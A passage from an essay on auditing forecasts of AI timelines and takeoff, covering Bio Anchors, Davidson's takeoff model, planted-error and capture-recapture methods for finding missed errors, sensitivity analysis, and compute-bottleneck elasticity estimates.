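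Alexander replied that looking into the case had made him believe this less. Only one usable study of algorithmic progress existed, so Cotra had little freedom over that number, and even if she had rounded it the other way, her date would still have been far too late. The reader answered that her 2022 update listed about five changes that shortened her timeline, none of which simply raised the rate of algorithmic progress. So a reasonable version of the model could have given an earlier date.

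Both claims can be partly checked. The study, by Hernandez and Brown, found that the computation needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. Cotra lengthened this to about 30 months because researchers could work directly on that narrow task, whereas nobody could yet measure progress towards transformative AI. In the rough calculation above, using 16 months instead cuts the wait from 21.6 years to 18.0. A halving time of 13 months, the fastest she cited from related fields, cuts it to 16.7. Both are well above the 11.7 years that the later data imply, so Alexander was right that rounding alone could not have corrected the date.

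The one main study, Hernandez and Brown, gave more than one estimate of the rate of progress. A commenter on Cotra's update pointed out that it had also found faster progress for some newer kinds of AI, including transformers, the design behind today's language models.

Cotra had more freedom to change the distance. With growth at 3.6 times a year, she would have had to cut the distance from 12 orders of magnitude to 6.5 to get 11.7 years. That is a huge change, but *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* notes that her distribution for the computation required spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Her update made several smaller changes that also bring the date closer. She decided that AI would only need to automate AI research, not science as a whole, to transform the world. She also found that she had underestimated the computation a dollar bought in 2020 by a factor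 of nearly ten. At 3.6 times a year, that correction alone brings the date about 21 months closer.

The reader was right that an earlier date was available, but this doesn't show that Cotra avoided it to seem respectable. She lists possible biases in both directions. A large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable, which encouraged her to revise slowly. But most of her friends believed in short timelines, and shorter timelines made her choice of career look better. She also admitted to spending much more time imagining worlds where AI moves fast than ones where it moves slowly. By this account, her search favoured earlier dates, and the model's date was still too late.

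Motive is hard to infer in such a case because each explanation predicts much the same behaviour. Suppose an author who gave in to social pressure has an 80% chance of later revising in line with prevailing opinion, and an honest author who made a mistake has a 70% chance, because opinion is partly a response to evidence. If the two explanations start out equally likely, seeing such a revision raises the probability of social pressure only from 50% to 53%. The timing further weakens the argument for social pressure, since Cotra's revision came before the release of ChatGPT, which changed opinion most. A suspected motive is a good reason to examine particular inputs, but an auditor can't use it to work out how far to move the date.

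### Whether forecasters usually err the same way

A run of revisions towards earlier dates would need no special explanation if forecasts of AI progress nearly always turned out too slow. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, gives some evidence that they do. He scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the public and superforecasters (people with excellent records on geopolitical questions) had greatly underestimated progress. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less, while company leaders slightly overestimated it.

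In December 2024, the median AI researcher in a survey of over 1,000 expected AI to solve a major open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. In August 2025, Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had reached 94% by September 2026.

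Todd's explanation shows how forecasts can err in the same direction even when the forecaster isn't reluctant to believe in fast progress. AI had begun improving faster in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last. Todd often forecast a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. This was a sensible hedge, but the new trend continued, so every forecast made this way was too low. An auditor should treat these misses as one repeated error rather than several independent ones.

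Epoch AI's review of an earlier survey found more mixed results. It compared the forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 with outcomes at the end of the year. Half expected AI to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, so the group was not sceptical.

| Question | Median forecast | Result | Forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks) | 1.1 | 1.13 | Slightly low |
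| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% | Slightly low |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% | Low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% | Low |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% | High |
| Revenue of three AI companies | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Very low |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | 2% | 0.625% | High |

Five of seven forecasts were too low, which gives p = 0.45 on a sign test, and two of the five were practically correct. The revenue forecast also started from too low a figure. The survey gave current revenue as $4.7 billion, partly from figures that were months old, when the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecaster expected revenue to grow 3.4-fold. The same growth from $6.4 billion would have given about $22 billion, so the low starting figure accounts for roughly half the miss on a logarithmic scale.

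The two sources even differ on FrontierMath. Forecasters in Epoch AI's review predicted its 2025 score almost perfectly. Several months later, on a different panel, Todd forecast a score lower than theirs for a date a year further off, and that was still more progress than most of the panel expected. The usual direction of error therefore depends on who is forecasting, and it doesn't hold for every model. Todd estimates that events have moved at 70% to 90% of the pace in AI 2027, whose timelines model had several errors that made its date too early. An auditor can use the general record to form a weak expectation about the direction of errors, but should still test the particular model and its reviewers.

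### Planting errors in both directions

An auditor can measure how one-sided the search is by planting known errors in a copy of the model and asking reviewers to find everything wrong with it. Suppose they find eight of ten planted errors that make the date too early, but only four of ten that make it too late. They also find eight real errors that make the date too early and four that make it too late. Dividing each count of real errors by the matching detection rate gives 8/0.8 = 10 and 4/0.4 = 10, so the model probably had ten real errors of each kind, and the corrections lean two to one because of the search.

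These detection rates determine the bias that remains when valid corrections leave some errors in place. If reviewers had instead found six of ten in each direction, the estimates would be about 13 and 7, which would point to a one-sided model.

Ten planted errors of each kind are too few for a firm answer. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of four in ten runs from 12% to 74%, so the four real errors could be part of a total of 5 to 33. A difference as large as eight in ten against four in ten would also arise by chance 17% of the time if the true rates were equal. With forty planted errors of each kind and the same rates, the interval narrows to between 25% and 57%, for a total of 7 to 16. Chance also affects how many real errors reviewers find, so even if the auditor knew the rate was exactly 40%, an estimate of ten errors would have a standard deviation of about four. Eighty planted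 errors would make a single model unreadable, so the auditor should spread them over many copies and reviewers.

The planted errors must also be equally hard to find in both directions. The easiest way to ensure this is to plant them in mirrored pairs. For example, one copy of the model might have a doubling time 20% too long, and another might have it 20% too short. To imitate a missing factor, the auditor can delete a source of delay from one copy and a comparable source of speedup from another. Each reviewer gets a random copy and knows that it contains planted errors, but not how many or which kind. Someone who isn't reviewing the model keeps the list of planted errors.

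Planted errors are usually easier to find than real ones, because changing a number is simpler than inventing a subtle conceptual mistake. But if real errors in both directions are half as likely to be found as planted ones, the true detection rates in the example are 40% and 20%, and the totals become 20 and 20. The auditor has underestimated the number of errors by half but has still correctly concluded that they were balanced.

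In the best-known experiment of this kind, Emerson and colleagues (2010, *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review*) sent an invented paper about a clinical trial to 238 reviewers at two orthopaedics journals. The paper had two versions with the same methods and planted errors, but only one reported that the treatment made a difference. Reviewers found an average of 0.41 errors in that positive version and 0.85 in the other. They recommended publishing the positive version 97.3% of the time, compared with 80.0% for the other, and gave its identical methods a higher score.

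If a timeline model had equal numbers of errors in each direction, and reviewers found one kind at twice the rate of the other, about two-thirds of their corrections would shift the date the same way. But the experiment varied the paper's result but not the direction of its errors, so it shows only that an unwelcome answer makes people search harder in general. To test whether it also makes them search for one kind of error, an auditor would need to vary both, by showing half the reviewers a surprisingly early date and half a surprisingly late one, with errors of both kinds planted in each version.

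AI reviewers make such large tests practical, because the same system can examine hundreds of copies without remembering the last one. *FLAWS*, a 2025 benchmark by Xi and colleagues, used language models to insert errors into 713 copies of published papers. GPT-5, the best of the five systems tested, included the planted error among its ten most likely candidates 39.1% of the time. Newer systems may well do better, but the benchmark measures only overall detection, because it doesn't pair errors that strengthen a conclusion with errors that weaken it. An auditor would also have to test each reviewer separately, human or AI, since one reviewer's detection rates are a poor guide to another's. If the model being audited is well known, AI reviewers may have read published critiques of it in training, and so seem better at finding its real errors than they would be on a new model.

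### Estimating what two reviewers both missed

Auditors can also estimate missed errors without planting any, by borrowing a method that ecologists use to count animals. *Capture-recapture* compares two independent samples of the same population. Say reviewer A finds a errors, reviewer B finds b, and m appear on both lists. If the reviewers worked independently, the share of B's errors that A also found, m/b, should be about the same as the share of all N errors that A found, a/N. This gives

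N = a × b / m

The auditor has to do this separately for each direction, as in the following example.

| | Errors that make the date too early | Errors that make the date too late |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 8 | 4 |
| Found by B | 6 | 3 |
| Found by both | 4 | 1 |
| Different errors found | 10 | 6 |
| Estimated total | 12 | 12 |
| Estimated missed | 2 | 6 |

The reviewers found ten errors of one kind and six of the other, but the estimated totals are equal. The small overlap in the right-hand column suggests that each reviewer found only a small share of the errors present.

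That conclusion depends on a single shared error. If the lists had shared two of the errors that make the date too late, the estimated total would have been 6 instead of 12. The simple formula also tends to overestimate the total when the overlap is small, and it can't be computed when there is none. Chapman's version, (a + 1)(b + 1)/(m + 1) − 1, reduces both problems. It gives 11.6 errors that make the date too early and 9 that make it too late, with standard deviations of about 1.8 and 3.2.

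The method's main weakness is that it assumes the reviewers find errors independently. Suppose a model has sixteen errors that make its date too early and sixteen that make it too late, and both reviewers think the date is too early. They look everywhere for errors of the first kind, and each finds eight, four in common. The estimate is 8 × 8/4, or 16, which is right. For errors of the second kind, both check only the obvious places, which contain eight. Each finds four, two in common, so the estimate is 4 × 4/2, or 8. The eight errors in places where neither reviewer looked don't affect the calculation. The auditor would conclude that the model had twice as many errors of the first kind as the second, when the difference came from how the reviewers searched.

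More generally, if both reviewers find the same errors easy and the same errors hard, the expected estimate is roughly N/(1 + v²), where v is the standard deviation of the errors' detection rates divided by their average. In the example, half the errors that make the date too late have a detection rate of 50% and the other half have a rate of zero, so v is 1 and the estimate is half the true number.

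Critics of Bio Anchors often focused on the same issue. Four of the criticisms that Ahuja and Schmidt collected were about simulating the environment for one strange anchor, the evolution anchor. The rate of algorithmic progress got much less attention, and Schneider-Joseph's point about the brain comparison seems to have gone unnoticed for more than five years. Someone who measured only the overlap on environment simulation might therefore have wrongly concluded that reviewers had found nearly everything. The critics also read one another's work. For example, Ege Erdil, who proposed two of the nine criticisms of the evolution anchor, gave Hobbhahn feedback on Hobbhahn's own criticism.

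The reviewers of the AI 2027 model weren't independent either. An auditor can't use the small overlap between Johnson's corrections and titotal's, because titotal wrote second and had no reason to report errors the authors had already fixed.

The numbers are useful only if reviewers submit their lists before seeing anyone else's and each examines the whole model. If one checks the hardware inputs and the other the software inputs, they will find few errors in common and the estimate will be much too high. It helps to choose one reviewer who thinks the date is too early and one who thinks it is too late. They may find very different numbers of errors, but the formula allows for that as long as they don't tend to miss the same errors.

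Planted errors can reveal shared blind spots. In the table above, the overlap implies that A found a third of the errors that make the date too late. If errors of that kind are then planted evenly across the model and A finds only a tenth of them, both reviewers have probably been searching the same small part of the model. The auditor should then trust the estimate from the planted errors more than the one from the overlap.

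### Adjusting the date and its range

Both worked examples suggest that the reviewers missed two errors that make the date too early and six that make it too late. If each error shifts the date by three months, the corrected model's date is still 12 months too late, and the auditor should move it earlier by that amount. If the estimates had instead shown that most of the missed errors were of the kind reviewers had mostly been fixing, the auditor would move the date further in the same direction as the corrections.

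A 12-month shift would be overconfident. By Chapman's formula, the reviewers missed only 1.6 errors of the first kind and 3 of the second, which reduces the adjustment to about four months. The standard deviations of the two totals combine to about 3.7 errors, or 11 months. Because this uncertainty is much larger than the adjustment, the main effect should be a wider range of dates.

Real errors also vary in size. If the missed errors were like the six measured effects in the AI 2027 record, which ranged from 1 to 13 months, the adjustment would be about seven months, with a standard deviation of about 22 months. A forecast's standard deviation of 30 months would then have to rise to about 37.

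A program can do this within the model's simulation. In each run, it draws a number of missed errors for each direction, draws a size for each error from the list of measured effects, and adds the total to the date. The number of missed errors can't fall below zero but could be very large, so it should come from a skewed distribution. This also gives the final range a longer tail on the side where reviewers searched less.

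Even this may leave the range too narrow, because the list contains only errors that somebody found. In the rough calculation for Bio Anchors, the error in algorithmic progress alone accounted for 8.5 years, far more than any error in the AI 2027 record. Under the original Bio Anchors model, a date as early as today's median forecasts had less than a 10% chance, according to Astral Codex Ten. An auditor who knows that some inputs received little work should therefore allow for at least one missed error much larger than any on the list.

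Forecasters may have already made part of this adjustment, as Lifland did in April 2025. Adjusting their overall forecasts would then count the same missing factors twice, so the adjustment should apply to the model's own output, with the original date published beside it.

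## Varying every parameter in both directions

A *symmetric sensitivity analysis* helps to locate the errors that reviewers missed, which an estimate of their number doesn't do. The auditor varies every parameter in both directions, over ranges justified by the same standard of evidence, and sees how far the output moves. A parameter that has a large effect but no row in the revision record is a good place to look for an error.

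### Setting the ranges

The auditor starts by listing every parameter, including constants that appear only in the code, and uses the same rule to set a low and a high value for each, such as the 10th and 90th percentiles of published estimates. Without such a rule, a reviewer who suspects that the predicted date is too early might test a growth rate down to the lowest figure anyone has proposed, but up only to the latest measurement. Whoever sets the ranges should finish before seeing any output, and it helps if somebody else runs the model. The model runs twice for each parameter, once at each end of its range, with the other parameters at their usual values. It then runs many more times with all the parameters varying together.

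Some parameters can't vary equally far in both directions. For example, Davidson's takeoff model raises research effort to a power, called the parallelization penalty, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. At the default power of 0.7, doubling the effort multiplies the output by 1.62. The power can't sensibly exceed 1, so it can move further below the default than above it. The auditor should keep that limit and note that it makes the range lopsided.

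### Why equal ranges give unequal results

A *tornado chart* shows the results of runs that vary one parameter at a time. Each parameter gets a horizontal bar that stretches from the output at its low value to the output at its high value, with the longest bars at the top. Arithmetic alone can make most of the bars stick out further on one side, so this pattern doesn't by itself show that the model or the ranges are biased.

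In the rough calculation for Bio Anchors, effective compute had to grow by 12 orders of magnitude, at a rate of 3.6-fold per year. The wait in years is the total growth needed divided by the yearly growth, both in orders of magnitude.

| Yearly growth | Orders of magnitude per year | Wait in years | Change in the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9-fold | 0.28 | 43.1 | 21.6 years later |
| 3.6-fold | 0.56 | 21.6 | None |
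| 13-fold | 1.11 | 10.8 | 10.8 years earlier |

The top and bottom rows change the logarithmic growth rate by the same factor, halving it in one and doubling it in the other. The later side of the bar is still twice as long as the earlier side, because growth is in the denominator. Varying the distance by three orders of magnitude moves the date equally in both directions, by 5.4 years. An auditor should therefore look for bias in the input ranges, and treat a lopsided output as suspicious only if it is more lopsided than the formula implies.

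The bar's asymmetry also affects the mean. If the three growth rates are equally likely, the median wait is still 21.6 years, but the mean is 25.2. Including uncertainty about growth therefore moves the mean date 3.6 years later, even if the modeller isn't biased towards later dates.

The AI Futures Project's model has a parameter of this kind, the growth factor for time-horizon doublings. In January 2026 METR pointed out that this factor alone can move the Automated Coder milestone anywhere from 2028 to 2050, and that there is little data to set it. For comparison, the largest single correction in the AI 2027 record moved the median by 13 months. The factor's effect is also uneven. In the older model's formula, a factor of 0.92 means that AI needs 42 months of progress to reach a ten-year horizon. Lowering the factor by 0.08 cuts this to 26 months, and raising it by 0.08 increases it to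 73. METR gives the two dates but not the factor values behind them, so a reader can't tell whether the factor was varied equally in both directions.

### Varying parameters together

Changing one parameter at a time misses effects that appear only in combination. In the growth example, three more orders of magnitude add 5.4 years and halving growth adds 21.6, which sum to 27. Making both changes at once adds 32.4 years, because the three extra orders of magnitude take twice as long at the slower rate.

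A parameter can even seem to have no effect when it does. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI progress keeps accelerating although the number of chips and researchers stays fixed. The model requires two kinds of returns to exceed 1. *Efficiency returns* are the number of times AI's research output per unit of computing power doubles whenever cumulative research doubles. *Capability returns* measure in the same way how fast AI raises the limit that tasks only humans can do place on research. The formulas are

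efficiency returns = g_ν / g_R

capability returns = k × s × g_h / ((1 − σ) × g_R)

The table defines the inputs. The fourth column gives the lower of the two returns, calculated from the formulas using each input's range and the other inputs' baselines. The lower return decides whether an explosion occurs. The last column gives Tadepalli's estimate of how much of the uncertainty about an explosion would disappear if we learned that input's true value.

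| Input | Baseline | Range | Lower of the two returns | Share of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g_ν, growth of AI's efficiency | 0.92 | 0.42 to 2.02 | 0.49 to 2.35 | 45% |
| g_R, growth of research staff | 0.86 | 0.64 to 1.15 | 1.44 to 0.80 | 11% |
| k, how quickly longer tasks become rarer | 1.31 | 0.52 to 1.87 | 1.07 | 2% |
| σ, how well one task substitutes for another | 0.61 | 0 to 0.83 | 1.07 | 2% |
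| s, software's share of time-horizon growth | 0.46 | 0.31 to 0.71 | 1.07 | 1% |
| g_h, growth of the time horizon | 1.93 | 1.57 to 2.36 | 1.07 | 0% |

On a tornado chart, the last four inputs would have no bar. Capability returns start at about 3.5, and no single change brings them below the efficiency returns of 1.07. But if k is 0.52 and σ is also 0, capability returns fall to 0.54 and there is no explosion. When Tadepalli drew all six inputs at random 200,000 times, capability returns were too low for an explosion in about 15% of the draws.

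The shares in the last column are *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Let Y be 1 if an explosion occurs and 0 if it doesn't. The index for an input x is

S = 1 − E(Var[Y | x]) / Var(Y)

Here Var(Y) is the variance of the result across all the draws, and E(Var[Y | x]) is the average variance that remains once x is known. An explosion occurs in 49% of the draws, but in 0% of the fifth with the slowest growth in efficiency (g_ν) and 85% of the fifth with the fastest, so knowing g_ν removes much of the uncertainty. The six indices add up to 61%, and the other 39% of the variance comes from combinations of inputs. A Sobol index has no sign, so it shows how much a parameter affects the result but not in which direction. An auditor looking for one-directional revision therefore still needs the tornado chart.

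Even when a parameter varies in both directions, its range can favor one of them. The low end of k's range is the baseline divided by 2.5, but the high end is only 1.4 times the baseline. σ also usually falls below its baseline, because Tadepalli draws it uniformly from 0 to 0.83. These are the main reasons the simulation's median capability returns are 2.01, well below the baseline figure. The evidence may justify both ranges, but an auditor should ask why the baselines are so far from the middle. Here, changing the ranges for k and σ could raise the share of explosions from 49% to at most 56%, because efficiency returns exceed 1 in only 56% of the draws.

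Saltelli and Annoni (2010), in *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, give a geometric argument against varying one parameter at a time. If two parameters' ranges form the sides of a square, the one-at-a-time runs all lie within the largest circle that fits inside the square, which covers 79% of the square's area. With three parameters, the sphere inside the cube covers 52% of its volume. With ten, the share is 0.25%, so, as Saltelli (2016) puts it, the usual analysis leaves 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. For the sixteen main parameters of Davidson's model, the share is about four parts in a million.

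If the parameters' effects add, one-at-a-time runs reveal everything about the model, however little of the space they cover, so Saltelli's phrase "total blindness" is too strong. But models of AI progress multiply and divide their parameters, and many contain thresholds, as Tadepalli's does. Trying three values of each of sixteen parameters in every combination would take 43 million runs, so auditors sample combinations at random. Repeating the one-at-a-time runs from several random starting points is also an improvement, and it takes fewer runs.

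Random sampling can also mislead if it treats related parameters as independent. Tadepalli draws the six inputs independently because they come from unrelated data. But g_ν and s both depend on how fast algorithms improve, so if one is too low, the other may well be too low for the same reason.

### Two reviews of Davidson's model

Davidson's model shows what happens when reviewers test parameters in one direction. In its default scenario, AI can do all the world's cognitive work by 2040. In the model, the effective compute used to train AI grows as companies spend more and as hardware and algorithms improve. Once AI can automate 6% of tasks, investors notice and spending rises faster. AI also takes over a growing share of the research that improves chips and algorithms. Full automation requires 10^36 operations with the algorithms of the early 2020s. Davidson writes in *What a compute-centric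 framework says about AI takeoff speeds* that if the requirement were 10^31, he would give a 40% chance that takeoff lasts less than a year and a 70% chance that it lasts less than three.

Kannegieter's review and Crox's 2025 update proposed these changes:

| Proposed change | Source | Effect on full automation |
|---|---|---|
| Training data get worse | Kannegieter | Later, perhaps by years |
| AI of the 2020 type can't learn abstract reasoning | Kannegieter | Later, size not given |
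| Automation raises GDP less than assumed | Kannegieter | Later, size not given |
| Parallelization penalty of 0.1 instead of 0.7 | Kannegieter | 5 years later |
| China invades Taiwan | Kannegieter | 20 months later if it happens |
| New data on growth in effective compute | Crox | About 5 years earlier |
| New estimate of current automation | Crox | About 8 years earlier |
| Growth slows after 2025 | Crox | Later, size not given |

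Only one of Kannegieter's five arguments comes with a run of the model, which lowers the parallelization penalty from 0.7 to 0.1. That value is extreme, since doubling the research effort would then raise output by only 7%. The general concern about parallel research is reasonable. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* notes that two teams could do the same work, making the repeated work mostly worthless. But a commenter on the review objected that an AI that makes every researcher twice as fast doesn't add any parallel work, so the penalty shouldn't apply to it. This objection is a reason to test values above 0.7 as well, but Kannegieter tested only a lower one.

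An invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chips are made, isn't a parameter of the model. At the time, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave it a 40% chance by 2035, for an expected delay of about eight months. A symmetric analysis would pair it with a comparable speedup that the model also leaves out. Crox mentions one, that the reasoning models of late 2024 may have raised algorithmic progress from threefold to tenfold a year, but doesn't include it in any scenario. Kannegieter's argument about abstract reasoning has held up worst, given the mathematics that AI was doing by 2026.

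Crox's first change was the faster growth in effective compute, about 12-fold a year by Crox's own figures, which differ from those in the Bio Anchors comparison. The second was a guess that AI systems of late 2024, trained with about 10^27 effective operations, could automate 2.5% of AI research tasks. In the model, full automation takes about six orders of magnitude more compute than 1% automation, so this guess cut the requirement from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32. Crox admits that the 2.5% is hard to base on data and gives a range from 1% to 10%.

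Crox also made changes that slow progress. Growth in computing power falls from fourfold a year to 2.5-fold by the early 2030s as training runs become too expensive, and algorithmic progress slows as well. The central scenario still reaches full automation in 2027 or 2028. The headline date of about 2030 is the mean of that scenario, an aggressive one ending in 2026 and a conservative one ending in 2035. It is later than the central date mainly because the conservative scenario ends so much later than the other two.

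Part of that distance comes from arithmetic, because slow growth delays a date more than fast growth advances it. The rest comes from uneven inputs, since the aggressive scenario only continues growth at its current rate, while the conservative one cuts growth in computing power to 1.5-fold a year and algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.5-fold. No scenario has growth speeding up before AI takes over the research. Crox's two main changes made the date earlier, but the scenarios around them are skewed towards later dates.

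### Dividing a combined effect between revisions

Crox reports that the growth data alone move full automation from 2040 to late 2034, the new estimate of current automation alone moves it to 2032, and both together move it to late 2028. If we round late 2034 to 2035 and late 2028 to 2029, the separate effects are five and eight years, which add up to 13, but the combined effect is 11. Faster growth saves less time when less work remains to be automated, so the number of years attributed to each change depends on which is applied first.

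| Order | Years due to growth data | Years due to current automation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth data first | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Current automation first | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| Average | 4 | 7 | 11 |

Crox wrote that the growth data were responsible for about half the change. This is roughly right if the growth update comes first, when it accounts for 5 of the 11 years, but it accounts for only 3 if it comes second. The order matters to a sceptical reader because Crox describes the growth data as uncontroversial and the automation estimate as more debatable. Averaged over both orders, the automation estimate accounts for nearly two-thirds of the change.

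The averages in the last row are *Shapley values*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley invented to divide the gains from cooperation fairly among players. To find a revision's Shapley value, the auditor puts the revisions in every possible order, measures how far the output moves when that revision is added, and averages the results. With n revisions, the value for revision i is

φ_i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

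The sum covers every set S of the other revisions, and |S| is the number of revisions in the set. v is the model's output with those revisions in place. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the revisions in S come before i. Ten revisions can be ordered in 3.6 million ways, but they produce only 1,024 versions of the model, so the calculation is manageable. For longer records, the auditor can use a random sample of orders.

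Shapley values add up to the total change, so an auditor can use them to test for a lean without counting any overlap between revisions twice. But they require every combination of revisions to make sense. If one revision repairs code that another introduced, the auditor should average only over orders in which the repair comes later.

Kannegieter's five-year delay also depends on the model's other settings. The commenter found that changing the penalty from 0.7 to 0.1 added only three years with the commenter's settings and two with the model's aggressive ones, which reach full automation in 2027. Kannegieter agreed that the five years applied only to the default settings and added that the delay is longer with the conservative ones. Crox's changes also bring the date much closer, so the penalty would probably add less than five years after them. An auditor therefore can't just subtract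 Kannegieter's five years from Crox's eleven.

### A link hidden in the code

Neither review changed the curve that sets how much effective compute AI needs to automate each share of tasks. A critic who read the model's code found that this curve has an odd consequence. The user chooses the requirement for full automation and the ratio of that requirement to the one for 20% automation. The code takes the seventh root of this ratio, u, and calculates the other requirements by dividing the one for full automation by fixed powers of u, such as u^4 for 50% automation and u^9.5 for 5%.

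With the default requirement of 10^36 operations and a gap of 10^4, u is 3.7, and AI can automate 5% of tasks at about 10^30.6 operations. Suppose we decide that the hardest tasks are a thousand times harder than we thought, but don't change our estimate for the easiest 20%. We then raise the requirement to 10^39 and the gap to 10^7, which raises u to 10 and lowers the requirement for 5% automation to 10^29.5, about a twelfth of what it was. Investors in the model therefore notice AI about two and a half years earlier, just because the last tasks became harder. When the critic rewrote the curve to remove this link, the early milestones didn't move, and takeoff lasted 11 years instead of 8.6.

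Varying only the settings that users can see would never reveal this, so the exponents in the code belong on the auditor's list. They can also change the final date. Davidson chose the curve partly for convenience, and expects the gap between 1% and 20% automation to be at least about as large as the gap between 20% and 100%. When the critic adjusted the curve to match this view, full automation came more than two years earlier. Crox also preferred a different curve, but found that changing it made little practical difference. However, Crox had already tied the curve to an estimate of what AI could do in 2024.

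The critic also questioned Davidson's general conclusion that, if full automation is equally difficult either way, a slower takeoff means it arrives earlier. Widening the gap has this effect in the model because AI starts helping with research sooner. But whatever makes takeoff slow might also make AI a poorer substitute for human researchers. When the critic changed both parameters together and removed the model's option of trading training compute for running compute, a slower takeoff went with later full automation. So a conclusion that holds for every value of one parameter can still fail if whatever changes that parameter also changes others.

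### Whether computing power would limit a takeoff

Neither review examined how well AI researchers could make up for a shortage of computing power. The question matters because AI companies test ideas by running experiments on their chips. If research needs a fixed amount of computing power for each idea, millions of AI researchers would soon be waiting for chips. Economists describe such limits with this formula:

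Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is computing power, L is the amount of thinking done by people or AI, and α is the weight on computing power. The parameter ρ determines how well L can replace K. If ρ is negative and K is fixed, Y has a maximum however much L increases. With α at one half, that maximum is 2^(−1/ρ) times the present pace.

| ρ | Maximum speed compared with today |
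|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024 times |
| −0.2 | 32 times |
| −0.3 | 10 times |
| −0.4 | 6 times |
| −1 | 2 times |

Equal steps in ρ again have unequal effects. Changing ρ by 0.1 from −0.2 divides the maximum by about three in one direction and multiplies it by 32 in the other.

Epoch AI had used −0.4, based on a study of American manufacturing, to argue that a software-driven explosion would soon fizzle out. Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the value most likely lies between −0.2 and 0. He argues that studies of factories measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter or faster. He adds that over longer periods people reorganise production around whatever has become plentiful, and that AI could do this within days or weeks. He thinks it implausible that the maximum pace is less than ten times the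 present one, because abundant AI researchers could design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the unpromising ones early.

All of Davidson's arguments lead him to expect weaker bottlenecks, but some support only greater uncertainty. For example, he points out that the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold in the studies, whereas an explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. That is a good reason to distrust Epoch AI's ρ of −0.4, but the true value could as easily be lower as higher. He also says that the choice between −0.2 and 0 makes little difference until the amount of thinking has grown by several orders of magnitude. But by his formula, a thousandfold increase speeds up progress 32-fold if ρ is 0 and about 10-fold if it is −0.2, which is already a big difference. His paper revises towards faster takeoff compared with Epoch AI's value, but towards slower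 takeoff compared with his own previous report, which assumed a ρ of 0 that he now considers a bit too high.

Four months later, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) provided direct evidence from AI companies that could support either side. The paper covers OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As computing power got cheaper relative to wages, companies used more of it per employee, and the size of this response gives the *elasticity of substitution*, 1/(1 − ρ). If the elasticity is above 1, thinking can replace computing power well enough for an explosion to be plausible. If it is below 1, the computing bottleneck prevents an explosion unless ideas become easier to find as AI improves, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

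Their first model measures computing power directly and gives an elasticity of 2.58. Their second changes the model's structure by counting only experiments close in size to the largest training runs. Such experiments have become much more expensive as those runs have grown. With the same 27 observations, this one change reverses the conclusion, giving an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in theory, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra thinking is useless without extra experiments.

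Neither estimate is solid. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on the computing power that companies used for research, so they assumed that it was always a third of what the companies used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the second estimate badly wrong. The first model's result changed when they controlled for the size of training runs, which shouldn't have happened if the model were right. Its elasticity also fell to 0.89, on the other side of the threshold, when they calculated the price of computing power another way, although they write that their robustness checks all gave qualitatively similar results.

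Davidson has a good argument against the second model. Over the past decade, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of computing power, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did. Whitfill and Wu can't test this with their data, because they assume the number of experiments is constant.

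An auditor who had read only one of these papers would revise a takeoff model in one direction with some confidence. Together, the papers support a fair range for the elasticity from about zero to well above 1. It is better to run the model under each structure and publish the results separately than to average them. Tadepalli's simulation leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so adding this bottleneck could lower but not raise the 49% share of explosions.

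Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, avoid some of the problem by estimating the whole feedback loop at once. They calculate that progress would sustain itself if each one-point rise in an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate the actual figure at 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think it has been rising. They also ask AI companies to publish how they divide their research spending between staff, data, experiments and running AI. Yearly figures for spending on experiments would let Whitfill and Wu replace their weakest assumption with data.

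## Checking changes to the structure of risk-probability models

A sensitivity analysis varies the numbers already in a model, so it can't reveal a missing step or route to catastrophe. Since no probability exceeds 100%, adding a required step can only lower the estimated risk if the other numbers stay the same, while adding a route can only raise it. Six required steps at 80% each give a risk of 26%, and twelve give 7%. Three independent routes at 5% each give 14%, or 1 − 0.95^3.

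Reviewers who think the risk estimate is too high can therefore argue for a lower one without disputing any of the numbers, by pointing out something else that has to happen before a catastrophe. Those who think it is too low can point out another way for things to go wrong. Both will usually find something, because AI catastrophe is such an open-ended subject.

### When more detail shouldn't change the answer

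Twelve steps should give the same answer as six if the extra steps only describe the original six more finely. The rule for multiplying probabilities is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

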